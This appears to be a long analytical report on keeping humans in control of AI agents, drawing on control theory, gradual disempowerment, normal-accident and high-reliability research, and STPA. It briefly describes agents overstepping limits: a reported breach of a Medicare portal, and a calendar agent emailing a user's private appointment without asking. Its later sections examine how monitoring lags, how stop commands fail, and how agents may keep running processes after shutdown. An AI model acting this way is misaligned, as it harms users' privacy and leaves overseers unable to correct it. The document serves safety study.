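| 2 | 0.25 | −2 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −1.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1.75 |
| 5 | −0.03125 | 3.625 |

At step 2, the error is −0.5, but the controller is still correcting the earlier error of 1, so it pushes further in the wrong direction. The swings grow by about 22% per step on average (√1.5 ≈ 1.22). The rule, the measurement and the size of the correction were the same in both cases.

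If the controller removes a share k of the error at each step, the error dies away for any k between 0 and 2 when there is no delay, but k has to be below 1 when there is a delay of one step. If k were 0.5, the delayed controller would take the error from 1 to 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.125, and the error would settle toward zero. A supervisor with slow information can therefore either get it faster or make smaller corrections.

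People often fail to account for the delayed effects of their own actions. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1989) analysed 11 sessions of the beer game, an exercise in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next one up the chain, and it arrives weeks later. Customers' demand rises once, from four cases a week to eight, and then never changes. Players kept ordering because they overlooked beer that was already on its way, and then had far too much of it. Teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the lowest achievable cost of $204.

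The players could communicate little except their orders, so real managers with telephones may do better. Still, the game is good evidence that people underestimate delays even in a system with only four decision-makers and one simple change.

A developer who approves a single command avoids this problem because she decides before it runs, but the managers who set her rules don't avoid it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out about the breach of the Medicare portal, so anyone who tightened its rules in response could have been reacting to how agents behaved nearly two months earlier. Delay can make a person too late to prevent a harm, as the time inequality describes, and it can also make diligent corrections harmful in themselves.

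### Gradual disempowerment

In the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if AI improved only gradually and no AI system tried to seize power. People influence institutions by voting, buying and managing, but also because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that destroys its own people does not last. If AI can do the work, institutions will have less reason to serve people. The losses can also reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the government.

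Keeping a human in the loop for each loan does not put anyone in control of lending as a whole. Suppose every loan officer in a country's banks keeps the right to overrule an AI system's decisions. Banks whose officers often overrule it are slower and earn less, so they lose customers and start promoting officers who overrule it less. After ten years, a person still holds every post and may do the job conscientiously, but an officer who disagrees with how banks lend can change only a few loans before her bank replaces her.

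*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) considers Kulveit and colleagues' scenario similar to AI loss of control, though they do not describe it that way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in real use of AI, connects the scenario to individual conversations. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that fits human values less well, important work may increasingly move away from those values.

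*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed reply, argues that most people could lose power this way, but probably not everyone. It argues that people would still own the capital even if nobody earned wages, and they could tax whatever AI systems earned. As consumers, they would also influence which culture succeeded. The few people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have a strong reason not to let competition disempower them, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. The essay therefore predicts either that power will be concentrated among a few people or that there will be trouble from misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue what people want. Its guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of these outcomes.

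A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a discussion of the argument, adds that shareholders often know little about what their companies do and still receive the profits. People can evidently benefit from a system without steering it. But this depends on courts and governments to protect property rights, and Kulveit and colleagues question whether governments would keep serving people who are no longer useful to them. Taxing AI raises the same problem.

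Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An AI system that does what its developer wants could still speed up a competition that harms nearly everyone, whereas one that served humanity's considered interests presumably would not. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control. If AI loan officers lent more fairly and the public could still change the rules, people would have given up many small decisions without losing control of the lending system.

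Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes disempowerment worse. They leave out the opposition that large technological changes usually provoke, so in their account society slides into catastrophe with little resistance. Policy resistance could then be a safeguard, since voters and workers might adapt in ways that defeat a trend nobody wanted. Warnings about disempowerment could also help prevent it, as in Merton's example of Marx's forecast. But resistance can be slow and can harm the people who resist, as Romania's families found.

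Jedlička's objection is a strong reason not to treat the scenario as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives, but they have no fitted model that could show how strong each incentive is. Still, the bank example doesn't require anything unusual to happen, and it shows a problem that better approval prompts would not fix.

### When complex systems are steered well

Ashby's and Conant's theorems are certain wherever their assumptions hold, so applying them depends on checking those assumptions. Forrester's model is credible only if it matches what happens in actual cities. AcademyHealth's *Systems Science in Action* describes models that helped to change policy on cancer screening, childhood obesity and transport, but officials' use of a model doesn't prove that it was right. None of this supports Gall's "always". Feedback that offsets 30% of a policy's effect leaves the other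 70%, and the amount offset has to be measured case by case.

Measurement has weakened the plausible idea that drivers offset car safety measures by taking more risks. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled the lives saved. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, found that wearing seat belts reduced traffic deaths overall, but no significant evidence that drivers compensated by taking more risks.

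Stockholm began charging drivers to enter and leave the inner city in January 2006. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 20%, rose again when the trial ended that summer, and fell again when the charge returned in 2007. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues reported in *The Stockholm Congestion Charges* (2012) that the reduction had lasted. Drivers adapted, but the charge gave them a reason to adapt as the city wanted. The on-and-off pattern makes this better evidence than most before-and-after comparisons.

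Power grids show how people can supervise a system with far more variety than they could ever follow. Millions of customers switch appliances on and off at will, but the grid's balance depends mostly on their total demand. A shortage of power lowers the frequency of the current throughout the grid, so a single number summarises millions of disturbances, which is the kind of grouping that Ashby's arithmetic permits. Automatic controls at power stations respond within seconds, while human operators plan supply over minutes and hours. This arrangement works nearly all the time. When it failed in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the final collapse took less than a minute, and the operators were left to restore power over the following hours.

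## Can an organisation run a complex, dangerous system without serious accidents?

Power grids work nearly all the time, and organisational researchers have argued since the 1980s about what can be concluded from such a record. The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some technologies will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how some organisations ran such technologies with very few accidents. Their disagreement matters for a human in the loop because the organisation she works in largely decides what she sees, how long she has to act and what happens to her after a false alarm.

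### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown. Backup pumps started, but no water got through for eight minutes because someone had left two valves closed. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system opened a relief valve, which should have closed within seconds. It stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and cooling water poured out.

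During the Three Mile Island accident, the operators believed that a relief valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) explains that the light showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close. The valve had stayed open, and in the first 100 minutes about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, more than a third of the cooling system's capacity.

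Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace the lost water, and the operators reduced their flow. They had no gauge for the depth of water over the fuel, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. They had been trained not to let that tank fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure. The level was rising because water was flowing up through the tank towards the open valve, and steam forming in the reactor was pushing in more. The gauge was correct, but a high reading no longer meant that the reactor was full.

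Some of the other evidence suggested that the reactor was losing coolant. The pressure was falling, which did not fit a system filling with water. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the operators were used to high readings there. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve left out the fact that the reactor would go on losing coolant until someone closed a second valve behind it. After about two hours, someone who had just come on shift suspected the relief valve, and the operators then closed the second valve. About half the core melted, although little radioactivity escaped.

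In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures in the accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. The essay *High-reliability organizations* quotes his verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. According to BTW Media, the commission also found that the plant's operators had done better than the national average in their licensing. They had the authority to act, more than two hours to do so and equipment that responded to their commands, but like the Air France pilots, they did not understand what was happening.

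### Two properties and a dilemma

Perrow called Three Mile Island a "system accident", in which several failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way that no designer anticipated and no procedure or training course covered. He thought two properties together make a system prone to such accidents.

The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts and 166 million groups of three. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls "linear", most of those combinations don't matter, because a fault in the middle won't unexpectedly interact with one near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in either stage can affect the other.

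The second property is tight coupling, which means that processes follow one another so closely that people have little slack or time to step in. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised in 1999) treats time as central, since a tightly coupled process has to finish within a certain period once it has begun. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order of the steps or find a substitute.

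The two properties also call for different ways of running things.

| Perrow's example | Interactions | Coupling | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly line | Linear | Loose | Either will do |
| Dam | Linear | Tight | The centre |
| University | Complex | Loose | People on the spot |
| Nuclear plant | Complex | Tight | Both at once |

When a process is fast and its steps can happen in only one order, operators have to follow rules that someone with a view of the whole system worked out in advance. Those rules may be wrong when failures interact unexpectedly, and then only the people closest to the trouble can work out what to do. A nuclear operator therefore has to obey immediately and also improvise. At Three Mile Island, the operators followed the rule about the pressuriser when they should have broken it. But an operator who broke such rules whenever they seemed wrong would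 probably cause more accidents than she prevented. Perrow saw no clear solution except to redesign the system and accept lower efficiency.

He used "normal" to mean that such an accident is built into the system, though it may be very rare. He concluded that trying harder would not be enough, and that people should abandon, sharply reduce or completely redesign systems that combine both properties and could kill hundreds at once.

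### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

The Berkeley group, led by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, began by studying organisations that seemed to contradict this, including those running air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and flights from US Navy aircraft carriers. The group called them high reliability organisations, meaning that they run hazardous technology for years with very few serious accidents.

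*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports on time spent aboard two aircraft carriers. Aircraft land on a short, moving deck at close intervals, among other aircraft, fuel and weapons. Much of the crew is around 20 years old. Nearly all of the crew is replaced every 40 months, and half the officers leave each year. The ship is formally a strict hierarchy, but on the flight deck even the most junior sailor has the authority and the duty to suspend operations if he sees danger. Nobody punishes him if he is wrong, and his superiors often congratulate him in public if he is right.

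An aircraft landing on a carrier catches a cable attached to an engine that absorbs its momentum. Sailors must set four of these engines for the weight of each aircraft. Setting an engine for too heavy an aircraft can tear off the tailhook, and setting it for too light an aircraft can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, while up to a dozen people elsewhere listen to the settings and watch for anything unusual. Aircraft had landed on the carrier Enterprise 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, without a recorded error that lost an aircraft. Experienced crew members guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years, and Rochlin and colleagues put the error rate at about one in a million.

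That rate counts only the errors that nobody caught in time, so it measures the whole arrangement and not the first sailor's accuracy.

Air traffic control is more conservative. Controllers keep aircraft at least five miles apart, a rule that leaves time to correct a mistake, and they stay in their jobs longer than sailors do. La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) described how, when one controller's traffic became heavy, colleagues gathered behind her to watch for conflicts and make suggestions, then left when it eased.

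Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who worked with the group, later reduced the findings to five practices with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld:

- Preoccupation with failure. People treat small errors as signs that something larger may be wrong. Weick tells of a sailor who reported that he had lost a tool on deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until someone found the tool, and the next day the officers honoured him at a ceremony.
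- Reluctance to simplify. People look for details that do not fit the usual explanation.
- Sensitivity to operations. They keep track of what is happening now, as the listeners do on the deck network.
- Commitment to resilience. They practise recovering from trouble, which gives them more responses to choose from, as Ashby's law of requisite variety requires.
- Deference to expertise. In an emergency, decisions go to whoever knows most, whatever their rank.

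These practices are the group's answer to Perrow's dilemma. The carrier is centralised most of the time, but authority moves to the deck when something goes wrong. Constant training gives sailors a shared idea of how to use that authority, but it takes a lot of time. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to the crew and equipment.

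### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records on US nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley group. High reliability practices should have worked in the armed forces if they worked anywhere, because the forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to prevent an accidental explosion or war.

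Scott Sagan found a long series of close calls involving US nuclear weapons. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm. The figure was probably a bear. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

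As a safety measure, from 1961 the Air Force kept a bomber circling near the early warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the base went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that a nuclear explosion there could have destroyed the radar station and looked like the attack the bomber was there to confirm.

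Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He added that people in these organisations had a limited grasp of what was going on and that groups within them protected their own interests, so the organisations often failed to learn from accidents or learned the wrong lesson. La Porte replied, in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), that his group had described how some organisations achieve unusual reliability and had never claimed that good organisation rules out accidents.

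The record does not settle the argument. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Sagan's near misses can be read as luck or, since no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, as signs of a well-defended system. Volk Field fits both readings, because the alarm was badly wired but an officer got to the runway in time. Still, Sagan's evidence weakens the stronger claim that giving safety a high priority and plenty of money is enough, since the defence at Volk Field was so thin that it depended on a fast drive to the runway.

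### Why a second checker adds less than expected

Organisations often respond to an accident by adding another check. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of an agent's dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action in only 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects them both, such as a misleading summary from the agent. Those shared misses make up 2% of all dangerous actions. Each reviewer also misses another 8% for her own reasons, so together they miss about

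2% + (8% × 8%) = 2.64%

| Reviewers | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, if a fifth of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

The second reviewer still removes nearly three quarters of the misses. The third and fourth add almost nothing, because more reviewers cannot reduce the 2% that all of them miss. At that point it is much more useful to address the shared cause, for example by giving one reviewer the agent's raw commands instead of the summary.

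Redundant machines can all fail if people make the same mistake on each one. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a three-engined airliner that lost oil pressure in all its engines soon after leaving Miami in the 1980s, because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the new oil plugs. Aircraft carriers guard against this by having separate teams set the four engines that stop landing aircraft, so only an error at the command level can affect them all.

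Human reviewers may also relax when they know someone else is checking. In 1994, two US fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the first one's identification. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, reports that the second pilot could not see the helicopters clearly and said only that he saw two of them, and that each pilot assumed the other had identified them correctly.

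If relaxing raised each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 30%, with a fifth of the misses still shared, the pair would miss about 11.8% (6% + 24% × 24%), more than the 10% one careful reviewer would miss alone. Nobody has shown that reviewers usually relax this much, but an organisation could find out by planting test cases.

Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that redundancy can make a system less safe, using guards at nuclear plants as its example. Extra guards can share a weakness, leave the work to one another, or encourage managers to take more risks. An extra guard may also be a traitor. If one guard in 1,000 would help an attacker, a force of 100 has nearly a 10% chance of including at least one. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for the problems of shared weaknesses and guards relying on one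 another, but not for the problem of managers taking more risks.

Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show only that managers must think carefully about how many guards to use, not that more guards bring no substantial benefit. In the table, adding a second reviewer brings a substantial benefit, as Bunn argued, but adding a fourth does not, which supports Sagan.

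### Drift

The theories so far mostly concern a system as it is on the day of the accident. Organisations also change, and a safe one can become dangerous without anyone deciding that it should. This can happen through drift, in which small adjustments that each seem reasonable gradually reduce the safety margin.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained what pushes organisations towards accidents. He pictured an organisation working within three limits. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff cannot cope with the workload if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to keep their workload manageable. Both pressures move the work towards the third limit, which is the hardest of the three to see.

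One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. Managers had turned down requests for an indicator light. As Leveson and colleagues summarise the analysis, different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable, and none of them knew how their choices would combine.

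The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the best-known case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. From 1981, engineers sometimes found that hot gas had damaged the rings, which the design did not allow for. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that the joint still had enough margin and recorded the risk as acceptable. Similar damage on the next flight looked normal, and slightly worse damage looked like a minor change. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules.

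On 27 January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in unusually cold weather, engineers at the company that made its boosters recommended waiting. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. According to Leveson and colleagues, the decision to launch relied partly on a backup ring in each booster joint, which failed along with the first ring.

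The engineers were right to worry but argued their case badly. The discussion that evening focused on flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all 24 earlier flights and found that rings had suffered heat damage on all four of the coldest but on only three of the other 20.

Past success gave the managers more confidence than it should have. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance that 24 flights in a row would succeed (0.99²⁴), so those successes were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

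The second was Columbia, in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had been coming off in flight for two decades, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The repetition at the same agency makes Vaughan's explanation more convincing. It also suggests that an organisation can drift again even after carefully studying how it drifted before.

A team that uses a coding agent can drift in the same way. A developer tires of approving a harmless command, so she adds it to the allowlist. The next week she adds another, and then a whole group of similar ones. After a year, the agent runs commands without review that she would have refused to allow on the first day, even though nobody ever proposed removing the approval step.

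### How well do the theories hold up?

Drift is easy to find after an accident because investigators know which anomaly to trace back. Dulac and colleagues report that NASA was flying the shuttle with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems in its critical components. Two of the shuttle's problems led to disasters. Anyone who had taken each waiver as a sign of drift and predicted a disaster from it would nearly always have been wrong. Perrow similarly complains that accident investigations in general ignore the plants that had the same faults but no accident.

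Perrow's own theory is even harder to test. A disaster seems to confirm it, but a long safe record doesn't count against it, because he allows system accidents to be very rare. Calling accidents "inevitable" adds less than it seems to, because small risks add up over many systems and years. If each of 440 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one in 40 years would be about 83%, whether the cause was interactive complexity, bad welding or drunkenness. Perrow's distinctive claim is that complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents than others. Researchers could check that if they could classify systems without knowing their accident records. But Leveson and colleagues quote Perrow's admission that he had quite possibly inferred each system's complexity and coupling partly from how often it failed.

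They also argue that Perrow's classification predicts badly. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the most dangerous group, yet commercial flying is very safe. Mining ranks low on both properties but has killed many people. One problem is that Perrow classified whole industries, although engineers can build a reactor or a spacecraft with tighter or looser coupling. He also focused too much on redundancy as a safety measure. Extra parts add complexity, but designers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one or remove unnecessary connections.

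Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents and defines its concepts poorly. Perrow's judgements support the first point, since he says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents. But Rochlin and colleagues, in their article on aircraft carriers, listed Bhopal and Chernobyl as disasters that did meet Perrow's criteria. This supports Hopkins's second point, because the criteria are too loose if careful readers and the theory's inventor disagree about such well-known accidents.

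Even the cause of the Three Mile Island accident is disputed. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, contrasts Perrow's account with one based on management failures. Eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the operators had no direct sign that the valve was open, the emergency pumps started, and the level in the pressuriser rose quickly. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they interrupted the emergency cooling, but they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged his company to warn its customers, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island.

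The earlier incident is good evidence that Perrow was right to defend the operators, since a different crew had made the same mistake. But it badly weakens his claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident. His best reply is that companies receive many warnings and can tell only afterwards which ones mattered. That is true of vague warnings, but this one described the fault, the misleading gauge and the wrong response. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters, goes further. It says it is a misconception that catastrophes generally come from unforeseeable interactions, and that people usually knew of the hazards but failed to act for social, political and economic reasons.

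The Berkeley group chose organisations with good safety records and then looked for what they had in common. This can't show which practices made them safe, because organisations with serious accidents may have had some of the same practices. Roberts also defined high reliability generously, counting any organisation that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues object that failure is arguably possible at any second in hazardous work. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation with a disaster every day could qualify.

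Leveson and colleagues doubt that the Berkeley cases contradict Perrow. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. The carriers were training in peacetime and could delay or divert flights when conditions were bad. Safety is harder to maintain under other pressures, and it can disappear quickly. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship, killing nine people. Crew members whose job required them to question the commander had not done so. An article from APSF (2003), a foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, says the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours.

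The most serious reason to doubt that the experience of aircraft carriers applies to AI agents is that carrier technology changes slowly. La Porte and Consolini wrote that high reliability organisations have nearly full knowledge of their technology, which stays relatively stable. Leveson and colleagues say that carriers have seen only a few major changes in about 75 years. Rochlin and colleagues would object that the crew changes constantly and no two ships are quite alike, which makes a carrier a difficult place to learn. Both descriptions can be right, because the sailors were new but the machinery was old, and long-serving petty officers could teach them what usually went wrong with it. When a developer replaces its AI model every few months, even the most experienced supervisor has to relearn some of what usually goes wrong.

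The carriers also learned through accidents. Naval aviation lost more than 700 aircraft in 1954, while adapting to jets. Rochlin and colleagues expected the Soviet Navy, which was then fitting out its first large carrier, to need several training cycles of two or three years each and to lose lives during them. An organisation that runs a system capable of irreversible harm cannot learn this way.

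### What each side implies for a human in the loop

If Perrow is right, no approval step can support the strong claim in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Suppose one agent asks to delete old backups to free some space, and a developer who knows that the live database is healthy agrees. That afternoon another agent asks a colleague to approve a change to the live database that would be safe if the old backups still existed. The change goes wrong and the data is lost. Both approvals were sensible on their own, and closer attention to each command would not have helped, because only the combination was dangerous.

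An approval step helps with tight coupling because it gives people the slack that Perrow thought dangerous systems lacked. A company removes that slack if it speeds up approvals or lets dozens of agents act on one another's work before a person checks it. His theory therefore supports making the system safer before trying to improve the reviewer's performance. A company can do this by separating agents, keeping backups out of their reach and not connecting them to anything that could cause a catastrophe.

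The Berkeley group's findings suggest that a person can be a strong safeguard if her organisation makes her one. Any sailor on a carrier may stop the landings. By contrast, OpenAI's on-call staff understood much of what the agents were doing on 27 June and let the test continue. On a carrier, someone with half their suspicions would have had a duty to stop it. A company should therefore ask how often its reviewers halt something that turns out to be harmless, and what happens to them afterwards. If nobody has ever raised a false alarm, the reviewers are probably too reluctant to object.

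Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor's authority works only because he may stop a landing but not order one. An aircraft that flies round again over empty sea is safe, but at a busy airport the same manoeuvre has brought aircraft close to others that were taking off. Refusing a coding agent's command is usually safe too, which makes this one of the easier practices to copy. Halting an agent halfway through moving a database is riskier, because it may leave both copies unusable. Companies can give junior staff the power to stop such work only after engineers have made stopping safe.

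Drift affects the reviewer too, because she compares today's request with those she approved last month. If the requests have slowly become riskier, each one will look ordinary. Someone outside the team can compare current approvals with the limits the company wrote down when it first deployed the agent. Vaughan's account gives a reason to keep that job separate, because the engineers accepted the damaged rings even though they were neither lazy nor dishonest and knew the joint better than anyone.

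## What does safety engineering find when it is applied to AI agents at a developer?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer whose group criticised both Perrow and the Berkeley researchers, treats safety as a matter of control. In her theory, people are safe only while a system stays within certain limits, which managers, operators and automatic devices all help to maintain. If their control is inadequate, an accident can happen even though no part has broken. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of how governments manage their algorithms, contrasts her theory with older explanations based on human error, broken components or a poor safety culture.

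*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who adds an appointment to her calendar for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. It clashes with a work meeting, so an AI agent asks whether to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and she agrees. Without asking her, the agent then emails her colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment. The calendar and the email program both worked, and her approval was sensible, but nothing controlled what information could pass from the calendar to the email.

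### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such gaps before an accident. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to a coding agent working inside the company that developed it. The company in their analysis is a composite drawn from public documents, and it already has code review, sandboxes and monitoring.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that cause a loss if circumstances are bad enough. Carlucci and colleagues list six losses and concentrate on the loss of the company's secrets and the loss of human control over its code and infrastructure. Their eight hazards include safeguards that do not match what the model can do and an agent that works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.

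Each hazard is turned into a requirement that rules it out, for example that the safeguards must match the model's abilities at all times. A second requirement is that if they do not match, the company must notice and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Here a safety team and a software engineer can both stop the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. Each controller acts on its picture of what it controls, called a process model. This picture may be wrong or out of date. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators believed a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

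In the third step, analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA allows four possibilities.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the safety team's stop command |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is necessary | The agent is producing harmful output and the team does not stop it |
| Someone gives it when it causes a hazard | The team stops an agent that is working normally |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The team stops the agent after it has already produced harmful output |
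| It ends too soon or lasts too long | None listed |

Carlucci and colleagues found 22 unsafe actions across seven commands. Stopping a healthy agent belongs in the table because the stop may interrupt a change halfway and corrupt the code or data. A false alarm may also make colleagues less willing to act on the next alarm.

The last step is to look for causes. A controller may decide badly despite having correct information, or the information may be false, late or missing. A correct command may not arrive, or it may arrive but not have the expected effect. The first two causes cover most cases where a person fails to see, understand or object, and the other two cover cases where the system does not obey. Carlucci and colleagues began with about 250 specific scenarios and grouped them into 35 general types.

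### A stop command that comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues give two main reasons why the safety team might stop the agent too late. The team may recognise the danger but have to follow a slow procedure before acting, or the warning may get delayed or lost on its way to them.

Suppose an agent is working through a list of tasks, and at 10:00 it finishes a change with a dangerous flaw. A reviewer merges the change at 10:10, and an automatic system releases it at 10:20. The monitoring system reads the record of each task after it is finished, and a person sees its warning at 10:30. (OpenAI describes a delay of about half an hour in its own monitoring.) She takes 10 minutes to understand the warning and 20 to get permission to stop the agent, so she stops it at 11:00, 40 minutes after the release.

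| Improvement | Agent stops at | Compared with the release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11:00 | 40 minutes late |
| She needs no permission | 10:40 | 20 minutes late |
| The warning takes 5 minutes | 10:35 | 15 minutes late |
| Both | 10:15 | 5 minutes early |

Neither improvement is enough alone. Even stopping the agent at 10:15 would not undo the change, because the reviewer has already merged it, so she would also have to halt the release. Carlucci and colleagues list this as a separate cause of loss, in which automated systems pick up the harmful output before the stop command arrives.

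Longer tasks make the delay worse. Developers let some agents run for hours or a whole day, and if the monitor waits until the end, a flaw from the first hour may go unexamined until the evening. Warnings can also wait in a queue. OpenAI reported that its monitoring passed on about 1,000 moderately serious cases for investigation in five months, or six or seven a day.

Carlucci and colleagues require oversight to be faster than the agent for every action that affects safety. Where it isn't, the company should slow the agent down or hold back its output. In the example, holding each change until someone had dealt with any warning about it would have prevented the release, but would have delayed each change by half an hour or more. That delay seems acceptable for most software, although a team repairing a live service in an emergency would want an exception, and the number of exceptions tends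 to grow.

A stop command can fail even if it arrives on time. The agent may have started other programs that keep running, or the shutdown may need the agent's cooperation. A company may withdraw a permission while the agent still holds a credential the company issued earlier. When OpenAI shut down the model after the Hugging Face attack, it missed one version.

### Powers without a named owner

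Engineers use Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) when they have only a description of how a system should run. Carlucci and colleagues assembled such a description from companies' safety frameworks, their reports on particular models, and laws in force. For each of 21 control relationships, they recorded who acts, what they act on and what information they get back. They recorded a gap instead of guessing when the documents left something out.

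The documents describe monitoring and code review in some detail, but they do not name anyone responsible for four important jobs:

- maintaining the rules on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting incidents to the regulator

Californian law requires large developers to assess those risks and report serious incidents, so an outsider could reasonably expect to learn who does it.

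The documents also describe allowlists and sandboxes without identifying who writes the rules they enforce. Code reviewers examine one change at a time, so they may never see how much the rules have changed over a year.

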